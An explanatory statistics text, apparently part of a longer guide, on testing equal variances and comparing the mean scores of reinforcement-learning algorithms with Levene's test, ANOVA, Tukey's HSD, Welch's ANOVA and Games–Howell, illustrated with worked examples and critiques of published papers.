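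Three older tests compare sample variances directly. The two-sample F-test divides one group's variance by the other's. Hartley's test extends this to several groups by dividing the largest variance by the smallest. Bartlett's test compares the logarithm of the pooled variance with the average logarithm of the separate variances, so it uses every group's variance.

All three reject equal variances in the late scores more strongly than Levene's test does. Hartley's ratio is 201.6/2 = 100.8, against a critical value of 10.8 for three groups of six. Bartlett's test gives a p-value of about one in a million. However, these results depend on the scores being normally distributed, and six runs per group are too few to check that.

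The dependence comes from the formula for how much a sample variance varies:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s^2) = \frac{\sigma^4}{n}\left(\kappa - \frac{n-3}{n-1}\right).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations divided by $\sigma^4$. It is 3 for a normal distribution and larger for distributions that produce occasional extreme scores. With six runs, the variance of $s^2$ is $0.4\,\sigma^4$ for normal scores but $1.4\,\sigma^4$ for exponential ones, whose kurtosis is 9. This extra scatter makes tests that take their critical values from the normal distribution more likely to find a difference when the true variances are equal.

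Adding runs doesn't fix this. As $n$ grows, the variance of $s^2$ stays $(\kappa - 1)/2$ times what it would be for normal scores, or four times for exponential scores. George Box made this point in 1953, and according to Gastwirth and colleagues, he thought Bartlett's test was more useful for testing normality than for testing equal variances. Levene's test avoids most of the problem because it uses the data to estimate how much the distances vary, instead of assuming it.

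In the clinical-trials simulations, Bartlett's test had a false-positive rate of almost 10 per cent for two groups with skewed scores, across most sample sizes. *A Comparative Study of Tests for Homogeneity of Variances* compared seven tests and found that the F-test and Bartlett's test were much more sensitive than the other five to non-normal data and outliers. The F-test is still easy to use by accident because, according to SAS's *Usage Note 22526*, SAS prints it by default next to every two-sample t-test.

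### Power with five to ten runs

The median version of Levene's test rarely gives a false alarm in small samples, but it also misses large differences in variance. *A bootstrap test for equality of variances* (Cahoy, 2018) estimated the test's power at the 5 per cent level from 1,000 simulated experiments for each combination. These are the rates at which the test detected a real difference in variance between groups with normally distributed scores.

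| True variances | 5 runs | 7 runs | 10 runs | 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 8% | 32% | 67% | 91% |
| 1, 10 and 10 | not simulated | 19% | 59% | 90% |
| 1, 3 and 5 | not simulated | 9% | 28% | 50% |
| 1, 10, 10 and 10 | not simulated | 15% | 47% | 84% |

With five runs per algorithm, Levene's test would fail to detect a tenfold difference in variance more than nine times in ten. Power was mostly even lower for distributions with heavier tails. For exponential scores with variances of 1 and 10, power was 38 per cent at ten runs.

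A variance estimated from a few runs is very imprecise. With six normally distributed scores, $s^2$ falls between 0.17 and 2.57 times the true variance 95 per cent of the time. If one algorithm has ten times the true variance of another, the ratio of their sample variances will be below 3 in about one experiment in ten.

Measuring distances from the median also makes the test conservative, because it constrains some of the distances. With an odd number of runs, one distance is always zero because the median is one of the scores. With an even number, the two middle scores are always equally far from the median. With five runs, Cahoy found false-positive rates of 0 to 1 per cent instead of the intended 5 per cent.

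The erratic group also inflates the denominator of $W$. In the worked example, C's distances account for 325.3 of the within-group sum of squares of 333.3. If every run of A had scored exactly 80 and every run of B exactly 85, the variance ratio would be infinite, but $F$ would rise only from 8.41 to 10.5.

Two modifications recover some of the lost power. The Hines and Hines method, as Gastwirth and colleagues describe it, drops the forced zero from groups of odd size. In groups of even size, it replaces the two equal middle distances with a single value $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. Each group loses one degree of freedom. For the late scores, this gives F(2, 12) = 11.5 and p = 0.0016.

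The other modification keeps the statistic but replaces the F-distribution with a bootstrap. The researcher subtracts each group's median from its scores, pools the results, and repeatedly draws new groups at random from the pool. The p-value is the share of these artificial data sets with a larger $W$ than the real one. In Cahoy's simulations of two groups of five normal scores, the bootstrap raised power from 8 to 29 per cent while keeping the false-positive rate at 4 per cent, but it still missed a tenfold difference most of the time.

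Gabbrielli, Valkama and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Guidelines for selecting variability measure in limited-size ANOVA experiments*, calling Levene's test reliable from six replicates per group. But they used the test to decide whether a table should report one pooled standard deviation or a separate one for each group, and counted a decision as correct if the chosen figures were closer to the true values. When variances differ only moderately, the pooled figure can be closer, so failing to detect the difference may count as a success. Their results therefore don't show that six runs are enough to detect unequal variances. They do agree that the test has too little power to be useful at two or three replicates.

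### From "not rejected" to "equal"

Because Levene's test has so little power with only a few runs, a large p-value is almost no evidence that the variances are equal. For the overall scores, the test gave p = 0.91, but C's variance was 1.7 times A's. If the scores are normal, a 95 per cent interval for the true ratio runs from about 0.24 to 12, so C's variance could be several times larger or smaller than A's.

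It is also easy to make the reverse mistake and read too much into one pair of groups. In *Subgroup Inconsistency and the Dilution Effect in Levene's Test for Homoscedasticity*, Gurvich and Naumova (2026) drew three samples of 15 scores. Levene's test on the first two gave p = 0.0305, but adding the third raised it to 0.0987. They say the extra group masked a discrepancy. However, they had drawn all three samples from normal distributions with the same variance, so the pairwise result was a false positive and the non-significant result for all three groups was correct. Adding groups with intermediate spread can dilute a real difference in the same way, but not every added group does this. In the worked example, comparing C with A alone gives p = 0.015 for the late scores, and adding the steady Algorithm B lowers it to 0.0036.

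A machine-learning paper from February 2026 relied on a non-significant Levene's test in a much larger sample. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied language models that learn by attempting questions whose answers a program can check. Each attempt is a rollout. Training normally gives every question the same number of rollouts, and they proposed giving more to questions that add more noise to the model's updates. For one common training algorithm, they derived the noise from a question with $n$ rollouts as

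$$\frac{4\,\sigma_Z^2\,p(1-p)}{n-1},$$

where $p$ is the model's probability of answering correctly and $\sigma_Z^2$ is the variance, over rollouts, of the size of the gradient (the direction and strength of the change that a rollout suggests to the model's weights). If $\sigma_Z^2$ is the same for every question, it drops out of the allocation, and the method only has to predict $p$.

To check that assumption, Nguyen and colleagues ran the median version of Levene's test on 600 questions with 16 rollouts each, using the model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The groups are questions and the observations are rollouts, not training runs, so the test has 599 and 9,000 degrees of freedom. For gradient size, the p-values were 0.27 at the start of training, 0.48 after half a pass through the data and 0.38 after a full pass. For a second measure, the sum of the gradient's components, they were 0.50, 0.41 and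 0.38 at the same points. O'Brien's test, which compares adjusted squared distances, gave 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24 for gradient size. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the failure to reject "supports our assumption" that the variances are equal across all questions.

A failure to reject supports equal variances only to the extent that the test could have detected unequal ones. With 600 questions as groups, the test rejects when $W$ exceeds about 1.10. Suppose gradient sizes are roughly normal within each question, and half the questions have a standard deviation 10 per cent above the average and half 10 per cent below, so that their variances differ by a factor of 1.5. $W$ would then average about 1.16, and the test would reject about four times in five. However, it would usually miss a few questions with unusually large variances. If three of the 600 had twice the usual standard deviation,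 $W$ would average only about 1.04.

The p-values also support equal variances less than they appear to. When groups of 16 normal scores have equal variances, the forced distances around the median lower the average $W$ from 1 to about 0.92, and a typical p-value would be near 0.9. Values between 0.27 and 0.50 are therefore lower than equal variances would usually produce. Skewed gradient sizes would weaken this argument (for exponential ones, a typical p-value is about 0.7), so these p-values are at most a hint of unequal variances.

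The test is reasonable evidence that $\sigma_Z^2$ did not vary widely across questions for this one small model, but not that the variances were exactly equal, which would be surprising for 600 different questions. The method may need only rough equality. Under the formula above, the best value of $n - 1$ is proportional to $\sigma_Z$, so a question whose standard deviation is 10 per cent higher should get only about 10 per cent more rollouts. Estimating how much $\sigma_Z$ varies between questions would have addressed rough equality directly, as would an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a stated limit.

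### Unequal variance as a finding

Levene devised his test as a check to make before comparing means, a use that statisticians now dispute. But often the spread itself is what matters. Gastwirth and colleagues give the example of several ways to deliver the same average dose of a drug, where the best is the one whose dose varies least. Similarly, a developer who can train only one model may prefer B to C, despite C's higher late mean, because B's worst run scored 83 and C's scored 70. A developer who can train six models and keep the best would prefer C, whose top run reached 110.

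When the groups have a natural order, such as increasing amounts of exploration noise, Gastwirth and colleagues recommend testing for a trend. The researcher fits a straight line to the distances, using the order of the groups as the predictor, and tests whether its slope is zero. This test has more power than the general test if the spread rises or falls steadily.

However, Levene's test is poor at detecting rare failures. A hypothetical Algorithm D that scores 90 in five runs and 0 in the sixth has a variance of 1,350, 675 times that of A or B. Its distances from the median are five zeros and a 90. Comparing D with the late scores of A and B gives F(2, 15) = 0.87 and p = 0.44, because the single failure raises the average distance but raises the variation within the group even more. Measuring distances from the mean gives p = 0.014, but that version isn't trustworthy for scores this skewed.

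The large p-value is reasonable, because one failure is weak evidence of how often an algorithm fails. If all three algorithms were equally likely to fail, a single failure among the 18 runs would come from D a third of the time. But the p-value alone doesn't show that a run collapsed. Plotting every run's score and counting failures, using a definition of failure fixed in advance, would reveal the collapse. It would take many more runs to establish that D fails more often than A or B.

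## ANOVA and Tukey's HSD when variances are equal

The overall scores of algorithms A, B and C have means of 60, 55 and 50. Their sample variances of 4, 4 and 6.8 are close enough that the true variances could well be equal. Such data are usually analysed with one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), an omnibus test of whether all the group means are equal, and Tukey's Honestly Significant Difference (HSD), a post-hoc pairwise procedure that shows which pairs differ. Both methods measure differences between means against a single pooled estimate of run-to-run variance.

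### Two estimates of one variance

Suppose $k$ algorithms, each run $n$ times, have the same true mean and the same run-to-run variance $\sigma^2$. ANOVA estimates $\sigma^2$ in two ways and compares the estimates.

The within-group estimate uses only the scatter of runs around their own group's mean. This is the pooled variance,

$$s_p^2 = \frac{\sum_i (n_i - 1)s_i^2}{N-k},$$

where $N$ is the total number of runs. With equal group sizes, it is the average of the groups' variances, here (4 + 4 + 6.8)/3 = 4.93.

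The between-group estimate uses only the group means. A mean of $n$ runs has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so multiplying the variance of the group means by $n$ also gives an estimate of $\sigma^2$. The means 60, 55 and 50 have a sample variance of 25, so with $n = 6$ the estimate is 6 × 25 = 150.

If the true means $\mu_i$ differ, the within-group estimate still averages $\sigma^2$, but the between-group estimate rises to an average of

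$$\sigma^2 + \frac{n}{k-1}\sum_i(\mu_i - \bar{\mu})^2 .$$

The test statistic $F$ is the between-group estimate divided by the within-group estimate. It should be near 1 when the algorithms have equal true means, and larger when they don't.

Textbooks usually present the same calculation as a division of the total variation into two parts, which also works for groups of unequal size:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(x_{ij}-\bar{x})^2}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\sum_i n_i(\bar{x}_i - \bar{x})^2}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_i)^2}_{\text{within groups}} .$$

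Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives a mean square. There are $k-1$ degrees of freedom between groups, because the $k$ group means vary around one overall mean, and $N-k$ within groups, because the $N$ scores vary around $k$ group means.

| Overall scores | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between groups | 300 | 2 | 150 |
| Within groups | 74 | 15 | 4.93 |
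| Total | 374 | 17 | |

The result is F(2, 15) = 150/4.93 = 30.4, far above the 5 per cent threshold of 3.68. With three groups, the p-value is the within-group share of the total sum of squares, raised to the power $(N-3)/2$. Here that is $(74/374)^{7.5}$, or about 0.000005. This is strong evidence against three equal means, but the F-test does not identify which means differ.

This p-value is exact if the runs are independent, the scores in each group are normally distributed, and all groups have the same true variance. Using separate training seeds for each algorithm makes the runs independent, but using the same seeds for every algorithm may not.

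Normality matters less for ANOVA than for Bartlett's test because the F-test depends mainly on the distribution of the group means, and averages are closer to normal than single scores. However, six runs are too few to rely on this when scores are very skewed.

The assumption of equal variance is harder to relax, because without it the denominator of $F$ has no clear meaning. Levene's test gave no evidence against equal variance in the overall scores. For the late scores, the pooled variance would be 68.5, which does not represent the variance of any of the three algorithms.

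### Why the largest gap needs its own distribution

Using three ordinary t-tests to find which of three algorithms differ raises the family-wise error rate to about 12 per cent. Researchers tend to notice the largest gap, and the largest of several gaps tends to be big even when the algorithms do not differ. If three group means come from one normal distribution, the highest and lowest are on average 1.5 times as far apart as the means of two groups chosen in advance. With ten groups, they are about 2.7 times as far apart.

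John Tukey's method, which dates from around 1950, takes the critical value from the distribution of that largest gap. The studentized range is

$$q = \frac{\bar{x}_{\max} - \bar{x}_{\min}}{s_p/\sqrt{n}} .$$

"Studentized" means that the denominator contains an estimated standard deviation instead of the true one. As Hemerik (2026) shows in *Multiple Testing*, a set of lecture notes, $q$ is also $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest t-statistic among all the pairs. Its distribution depends on the number of groups and the within-group degrees of freedom. Tukey's HSD calls two means different if they are farther apart than

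$$\text{HSD} = q_{0.05;\,k,\,N-k}\;\frac{s_p}{\sqrt{n}} ,$$

where $q_{0.05;\,k,\,N-k}$ is the value that the studentized range exceeds 5 per cent of the time when all the true means are equal.

In 95 per cent of experiments, no observed difference between two group means is wrong by more than the HSD, whatever the true means are. Let $e_i = \bar{x}_i - \mu_i$ be the error in the mean of group $i$, so that the error in an observed difference is $e_i - e_j$. All the $e_i$ come from the same normal distribution, centred on zero, so the largest difference between any two of them, divided by $s_p/\sqrt{n}$, follows the studentized range distribution. The HSD is calculated from the 95th percentile of that distribution.

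In 95 per cent of experiments, every interval $\bar{x}_i - \bar{x}_j \pm \text{HSD}$ contains the true difference between the two means. A false positive occurs only when the interval for two algorithms with equal true means excludes zero, and so misses the true difference. The family-wise error rate therefore cannot exceed 5 per cent.

For the overall scores, the critical value for three groups and 15 degrees of freedom is 3.67, and $s_p/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{4.93/6} = 0.907$, so the critical difference is 3.33 points. A beats B by 5 points, B beats C by 5 and A beats C by 10, so all three pairs differ significantly. The intervals for A minus B and B minus C both run from 1.67 to 8.33, and the interval for A minus C runs from 6.67 to 13.33. The size of A's lead over B remains uncertain because the interval is wide.

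With uncorrected t-tests that use the pooled variance, a gap of only 2.73 points would be significant. With a Bonferroni correction, the gap would have to be 3.45 points. Tukey's HSD is slightly more powerful than Bonferroni because it accounts for the runs that pairs have in common. Adding algorithms raises the critical difference, which would be about 4.2 points with ten algorithms, six runs each and the same pooled variance.

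The critical values of the studentized range have no simple formula, so researchers long relied on printed tables. Chmiel and colleagues (2022) report in *tukey_hsd* that some Python packages still interpolated between tabulated values. They added a direct numerical calculation to SciPy.

Group sizes may differ, for example if some runs crash or one algorithm is too expensive to train as often. Clyde Kramer extended the method to this case in 1956, and the Tukey–Kramer critical difference for groups $i$ and $j$ is

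$$q_{0.05;\,k,\,N-k}\sqrt{\frac{s_p^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_i}+\frac{1}{n_j}\right)} .$$

If A had 12 runs and the pooled variance stayed the same, the critical difference would fall to 2.80 for A against B or C, and to 3.23 for B against C. The value for B against C falls slightly because A's extra runs improve the estimate of the pooled variance. Anthony Hayter proved in 1984 that the Tukey-Kramer method keeps the family-wise error rate at or below the intended level when its assumptions hold. SciPy's *tukey_hsd* applies this method automatically to groups of unequal size. The method corrects only for unequal group sizes, so the true variances must still be equal.

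### The omnibus test as a gate

Tukey's HSD doesn't require a significant F-test, though many researchers run it only after getting one. The argument for its 5 per cent limit doesn't involve $F$. *The Tukey HSD is not a Post Hoc Test* objects to the label "post hoc" for this reason. A researcher can plan the pairwise comparisons before collecting data and skip the ANOVA. Wuensch, in *ANOVA vs Tukey HSD test*, calls requiring a significant F-test first "really rather foolish" and quotes a 1959 article in which the psychologist Thomas Ryan wrote that newer methods of multiple comparison did not require an initial F-test.

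The gate can change the result because the F-test and Tukey's HSD sometimes disagree. For groups of equal size, $F$ can be written in terms of the gaps between pairs:

$$F = \frac{n}{k(k-1)\,s_p^2}\sum_{i<j}(\bar{x}_i-\bar{x}_j)^2 .$$

$F$ combines all the gaps between group means, while Tukey's HSD compares each gap with a fixed limit. The two tests always agree when there are two groups, because there is only one gap. With three groups, the position of the middle mean affects whether they agree.

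With the pooled variance of the overall scores unchanged, if A and C were only 3.4 points apart and B were halfway between them, Tukey's HSD would find a difference between A and C, because 3.4 exceeds its threshold of 3.33, but the F-test would give p = 0.056. If A were instead 3.2 points above both B and C, the F-test would give p = 0.037, but Tukey's HSD would find no difference between any pair.

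Gurvich and Naumova (2021), in *Logical contradictions in the One-way ANOVA and Tukey-Kramer multiple comparisons tests*, generated examples in which the F-test and Tukey's method disagree in each direction at the 0.05 level. They drew three groups of ten scores from normal distributions with means of 10, 25 and 40 and a standard deviation of 25. In one sample, two means were close together and the third was more than 30 points lower. The F-test gave p = 0.048, but the smallest Tukey p-value was 0.060. In another sample, the means were 15.4, 25.5 and 46.3. The F-test gave p = 0.056, but Tukey's method gave p = 0.0496 for the difference between the lowest and highest means.

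The true means differed, and in each sample one test detected a difference that the other narrowly missed. Gurvich and Naumova call the second result a contradiction, because two means cannot differ if all three are equal, but the F-test's p-value of 0.056 does not show that all three are equal. A researcher who ran Tukey's HSD only after a significant F-test would have missed the difference in the second sample and gained no protection against false positives, since Tukey's HSD already limits them to 5 per cent.

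Some other procedures do require a significant F-test first. One is Fisher's Least Significant Difference (LSD), which then runs t-tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Hemerik classes LSD's control of the family-wise error rate as weak, meaning that this control is guaranteed only when all the true means are equal.

Suppose that four of five algorithms are equally good and the fifth is broken. The broken algorithm will almost always make the F-test significant, which then allows six uncorrected tests among the four equal ones. With many runs per group, the chance of at least one false positive among those six tests is about 20 per cent.

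The Hayter–Fisher procedure corrects this by using a studentized range critical value after the F-test. According to the CBU statistics Wiki's *More on the Hayter-Fisher multiple comparison test*, this value is smaller than Tukey's, so the procedure has slightly more power, but it controls the family-wise error rate only if the overall F-test is significant first.

### What the F-test adds

The F-test is useful when the question is whether the groups differ at all. *Comparing three groups* (Goeman and Solari, 2020) gives the example of patients classed as underweight, normal weight or overweight. A significant F-test would show that weight is related to the outcome, which is informative even if no pairwise difference is significant. Similarly, a machine-learning researcher comparing three learning rates may first want to know whether the learning rate matters.

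With three separate algorithms, a significant F-test on its own gives a developer little help in choosing one over another. Goeman and Solari call such a result "tantalizing but not informative" and advise researchers to decide which comparisons matter most before seeing the data. If C were a new algorithm and A and B were established baselines, only C against A and C against B might matter. Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one reference group, would then require a gap of about 3.13 points on the overall scores instead of 3.33.

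A significant F-test also guarantees that at least one weighted comparison of the means is significant by Scheffé's method, which corrects for all such comparisons. In Gurvich and Naumova's first sample, the difference between the low group and the average of the other two is barely significant by this method. Because Scheffé's method corrects for so many comparisons, it is less powerful for comparing pairs of means. The review *Comparing multiple comparisons* recommends it for unplanned combinations of means and lists Tukey's HSD among its recommendations for pairs.

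### Stepping down to smaller sets

Tukey's HSD requires the difference between every pair to exceed the threshold set for the largest difference among all the groups, which is stricter than necessary once the researcher has found one difference. For three algorithms, Goeman and Solari recommend a step-down version in which the researcher first applies Tukey's HSD, stops if no pair is significant, and otherwise tests each remaining pair with an ordinary t-test at the 5 per cent level.

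The second step needs no correction. If A and C have different true means, B's mean cannot equal both, so at most one of the three pairs can be truly equal and only one false positive is possible. If A and C have equal true means, the researcher has already made a false positive in the first step, and the 5 per cent limit there covers it.

In the worked example, the first step requires a gap of 3.33 points and the second requires 2.73. If B had averaged 57 instead of 55, with the same pooled variance, its 3-point gap from A would have been significant under the step-down version but not under Tukey's HSD.

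Goeman and Solari compare the step-down method with ANOVA followed by Tukey's HSD in a design with six observations per group and true means one standard deviation apart. The step-down method found more differing pairs in 26 per cent of experiments. At least in this design, very little of that gain came from dropping the F-test, since a procedure that started with the F-test and then ran uncorrected t-tests gave exactly the same rejections as step-down Tukey 97.4 per cent of the time. The gain came mainly from no longer holding every pair to the critical value for the largest difference between means.

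The Tukey–Welsch procedure extends the idea to any number of groups. Hemerik sets it out as follows:

1. Test all $k$ groups together by comparing their studentized range with its 5 per cent critical value. Stop if the result is not significant.
2. Test every set of $k-1$ groups in the same way, still using the pooled variance from all the data.
3. Within each set that was significant, test the sets with one group fewer, and continue down to pairs. A set that is not significant ends the search inside it.

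The thresholds become stricter for small sets. Sets of $k$ or $k-1$ groups use the full level $\alpha = 0.05$, and a smaller set of $p$ groups uses

$$\alpha_p = 1 - (1-\alpha)^{p/k} .$$

With five algorithms, this gives 0.030 for sets of three and 0.020 for pairs. These levels are below 0.05 because there may be several clusters of equal algorithms. If A equals B, and C, D and E equal one another at a different level, then both the pair and the trio could produce a false positive. The probability that neither does is about $(1-\alpha)^{2/5}(1-\alpha)^{3/5} = 1-\alpha$, so the combined risk stays within 5 per cent. A set of $k-1$ algorithms leaves out only one, which cannot form a second cluster, so the set can be tested at the full 5 per cent level.

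With three algorithms, a pair contains $k-1$ groups, so Tukey–Welsch tests pairs at the full 0.05 level and is the same as step-down Tukey. The `tukeyWelsch` function in the R package `asht` runs the general version.

Tukey–Welsch is more powerful than Tukey's HSD, but it only lists which differences are significant. The HSD also gives an interval for the size of every difference, with 95 per cent confidence in all the intervals jointly. Someone choosing an algorithm usually needs to know how much better it is, which is a good reason to prefer the HSD unless the number of detected pairs matters more.

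### Three multi-agent algorithms

In *Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Bapoo and Nyirenda applied ANOVA and Tukey's HSD to ten runs per group. Each action in their tasks combined a discrete choice, such as a type of movement, with continuous settings, such as the size of that movement. They started from three actor-critic algorithms, which train one network to choose actions and another to estimate how good those actions are.

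The multi-agent versions of Greedy Actor-Critic, Soft Actor-Critic and Truncated Quantile Critics are called MAGAC, MASAC and MATQC. In each, several agents learn from a shared store of experience, and the program combines their chosen actions into one.

Bapoo and Nyirenda trained each version for 5,000 episodes per run on two benchmark tasks, Goal and Platform, using teams of three, five and ten agents. The differences in their tests match the differences between the average scores for teams of three. On Goal, those averages were −7.914 for MAGAC, −8.239 for MASAC and −8.225 for MATQC, where higher is better.

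The ANOVA for Goal gave a between-group mean square of 0.3374 and a within-group mean square of 0.01023, so F(2, 27) = 32.97 and p was about 0.00000006. The standard error of one group's mean is $\sqrt{0.01023/10} = 0.032$. The studentized range critical value for three groups and 27 degrees of freedom is about 3.51, so the critical difference is 3.51 × 0.032 = 0.112.

| Pair on Goal | Difference | 95% interval | q | p-value |
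|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGAC minus MASAC | 0.325 | 0.213 to 0.437 | 10.15 | 0.0000003 |
| MAGAC minus MATQC | 0.311 | 0.199 to 0.423 | 9.72 | 0.0000006 |
| MATQC minus MASAC | 0.014 | −0.099 to 0.126 | 0.43 | 0.951 |

These intervals agree with the published ones. The paper labels the last row "MASAC – MATQC" and gives a positive difference, but MATQC had the slightly higher average, so the table above reverses the label. The paper's "SE" of 0.032 is the standard error of a single mean, which the studentized range requires. The standard error of a difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 0.045.

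Bapoo and Nyirenda report neither a test of equal variances nor the variance of any group, so readers cannot check the assumption behind the pooled variance. They can still put a limit on the effect of unequal variances. With ten runs in each group, the pooled variance is the average of the three group variances, so these add up to 3 × 0.01023 = 0.0307. The variances of any two groups can add up to no more than this, so the standard error of any difference is at most $\sqrt{0.0307/10} = 0.055$. MAGAC's smaller lead, 0.311, is 5.6 times that figure, so its advantage on Goal would hold even if one algorithm accounted for all the variation between runs.

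The comparison of MASAC with MATQC is less secure. Bapoo and Nyirenda take the p-value of 0.951 as "indicating similar performance", but, as with Levene's test, a large p-value does not establish equality. The interval is more informative. It includes differences from 0.126 in MATQC's favour to 0.099 against it, which rules out a gap as large as MAGAC's lead but not one 40 per cent as large.

Differences of that size are not negligible, judging by the paper's results. MATQC's average score rose by 0.116 when the team grew from three agents to five, and a gap of 0.116 between MATQC and MASAC would lie inside the interval. If most of the variation between runs came from either of these two algorithms, calculating the interval with separate variances would also widen it to about 0.15 on each side. Whether the two algorithms are similar depends on how large a difference matters, and the researchers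 would have had to state that beforehand.

The Platform results follow the same pattern, with F(2, 27) = 100.8. MAGAC led MASAC by 0.038 and MATQC by 0.036, both above the critical difference of 0.0075. MATQC scored 0.002 higher than MASAC, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.010 and p = 0.736. MAGAC's lead also holds under the same bound on the variances. On both tasks, the pairwise comparisons required a significant F-test first, but the differences were so large that this requirement had no effect.

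None of these tests covers the paper's main claim, that using several agents improves Greedy Actor-Critic. The ANOVA compared only the multi-agent versions. On Goal, the average rose from −8.551 with one agent to −7.914 with three, a larger change than any difference between the multi-agent versions. To test the improvement, Bapoo and Nyirenda would have needed to include the single-agent runs as a group in the ANOVA.

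## Welch's ANOVA and the Games–Howell procedure when variances differ

Welch's ANOVA and the Games–Howell procedure serve the same purposes as ANOVA and Tukey's HSD, but they estimate each algorithm's variance separately. This makes them suitable for the late scores of algorithms A, B and C, whose variances are 2, 2 and 201.6.

### What pooling does to the late scores

The pooled variance of 68.5 is 34 times the variance of A or B and a third of the variance of C. The means of 80, 85 and 90 give a between-group estimate of 150, so F(2, 15) = 150/68.5 = 2.19 and p = 0.147, which is not significant. The critical difference for Tukey's HSD is $3.67\sqrt{68.5/6} = 12.4$ points, and the largest gap between any two means is 10, so no pairwise difference is significant either.

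But B's worst run scored 83 and A's best run scored 82, so the scores of A and B do not overlap. C's wide spread hides the difference between them because it raises the pooled variance, and therefore the standard error of every comparison, including that of A with B. The standard error of the difference between A and B is 4.78 points when calculated from the pooled variance, but 0.82 when calculated from their own variances.

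Pooling has the opposite effect on comparisons that include C, making them look more precise than they are. The pooled standard error is again 4.78, but the separate variances give 5.83. If all three algorithms had the same true mean and only C varied noticeably between runs, Tukey's HSD would report a difference in about 9 per cent of experiments instead of the intended 5.

Unequal group sizes can make this much worse. Suppose the steadier algorithms, A and B, took little compute to train and had 12 runs each, while C still had six. The pooled variance would fall from 68.5 to 39.0, although C's mean would be no more certain. Under the same assumptions, the false positive rate would rise to about 25 per cent.

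### Welch's ANOVA

Bernard Welch published his omnibus test in 1951. It has the same null hypothesis as ordinary ANOVA, but it gives more weight to the means that the data determine more precisely. Chen, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Informing Acquisition Functions via Foundation Models for Molecular Discovery*, set out the full calculation, which has five steps for $k$ groups:

1. Give each group the weight $w_i = n_i/s_i^2$, which is one divided by the squared standard error of its mean. Let $W$ be the sum of the weights.
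2. Calculate the weighted mean, $\bar{x}_w = \sum_i w_i\bar{x}_i / W$.
3. Measure how far the group means lie from it, with $B = \sum_i w_i(\bar{x}_i - \bar{x}_w)^2/(k-1)$.
4. Measure the uncertainty in the weights, with $\Lambda = \sum_i (1 - w_i/W)^2/(n_i - 1)$.
5. Calculate the test statistic and its second degrees of freedom:

$$F = \frac{B}{1 + \dfrac{2(k-2)}{k^2-1}\,\Lambda}, \qquad \nu = \frac{k^2-1}{3\Lambda} .$$

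The p-value comes from the F-distribution with $k-1$ and $\nu$ degrees of freedom.

Steps 4 and 5 are necessary because the weights depend on estimated variances. If a group's sample variance is too small by chance, the group's distance from the weighted mean gets too much weight. On average, this inflates $B$. The correction divides $B$ by a number slightly above 1 and reduces the degrees of freedom. Both adjustments shrink as the number of runs grows, because $\Lambda$ approaches zero.

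For the late scores, the first three steps give the following values.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 3 | 0.030 |
| Share of the total weight | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.5% |
| Distance from the weighted mean of 82.54 | −2.54 | 2.46 | 7.46 |
| Weight × squared distance | 19.3 | 18.2 | 1.7 |

The last row adds up to 39.2, so $B = 19.6$. The uncertainty term $\Lambda$ is 0.299, which makes the correction 1.075 and the degrees of freedom 8.9, so F(2, 8.9) = 18.2. With three groups, the p-value is $(1 + 2F/\nu)^{-\nu/2}$, which is 0.0007 here. Ordinary ANOVA gave 0.147.

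Nearly all of this evidence comes from A and B. The same sum for A and B alone is 37.5, and including C raises it only to 39.2. The test therefore shows that the three means are not all equal, but it provides very little evidence about whether C, which has the highest mean, is really better than the others.

### The Games–Howell procedure

To find out which pairs differ, Paul Games and John Howell proposed a procedure in 1976 that combines separate variances with Tukey's studentized range. For groups $i$ and $j$, the statistic is

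$$t_{ij} = \frac{\bar{x}_i - \bar{x}_j}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_i^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{s_j^2}{n_j}}} ,$$

and each pair has its own degrees of freedom, from a formula known as the Welch–Satterthwaite equation:

$$\nu_{ij} = \frac{\left(\dfrac{s_i^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{s_j^2}{n_j}\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_i^2/n_i)^2}{n_i-1} + \dfrac{(s_j^2/n_j)^2}{n_j-1}} .$$

Two means differ significantly if $|t_{ij}|$ exceeds $q_{0.05;\,k,\,\nu_{ij}}/\sqrt{2}$, where $q$ is the critical value of the studentized range for $k$ groups. Because $q$ depends on the number of groups, the procedure needs no further correction for multiple comparisons.

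The degrees of freedom $\nu_{ij}$ measure how much information the data contain about that pair's standard error. If the two groups have the same size $n$ and equal variances, $\nu_{ij}$ is $2(n-1)$, or 10 for two groups of six. If one group's variance is much larger, nearly all the uncertainty comes from that group, and $\nu_{ij}$ falls towards $n-1$.

| Pair (late scores) | Difference | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | t | Critical t | 95% interval |
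|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | 5 | 0.82 | 10.0 | 6.12 | 2.74 | 2.8 to 7.2 |
| C minus A | 10 | 5.83 | 5.1 | 1.72 | 3.23 | −8.8 to 28.8 |
| C minus B | 5 | 5.83 | 5.1 | 0.86 | 3.23 | −13.8 to 23.8 |

The 5-point difference between A and B is significant, but the 10-point difference between A and C is not. C's average could be anywhere from almost 9 points below A's to nearly 30 points above it. A developer can conclude that B is better than A late in training, but six runs are too few to rank C.

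The overall scores have similar variances, so estimating the variances separately changes the results little. Welch's ANOVA gives F(2, 9.9) = 26.7 and p = 0.0001, and the Games–Howell procedure finds the same three differences as Tukey's HSD. The interval for B minus C widens from 1.7–8.3 to 1.3–8.7, while the interval for A minus B becomes slightly narrower. Some statisticians would use these two procedures every time, without testing the variances first, partly because the results change so little when the variances are similar.

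Both procedures are parametric. They allow unequal variances but still assume that the runs are independent and that each group's mean is approximately normally distributed.

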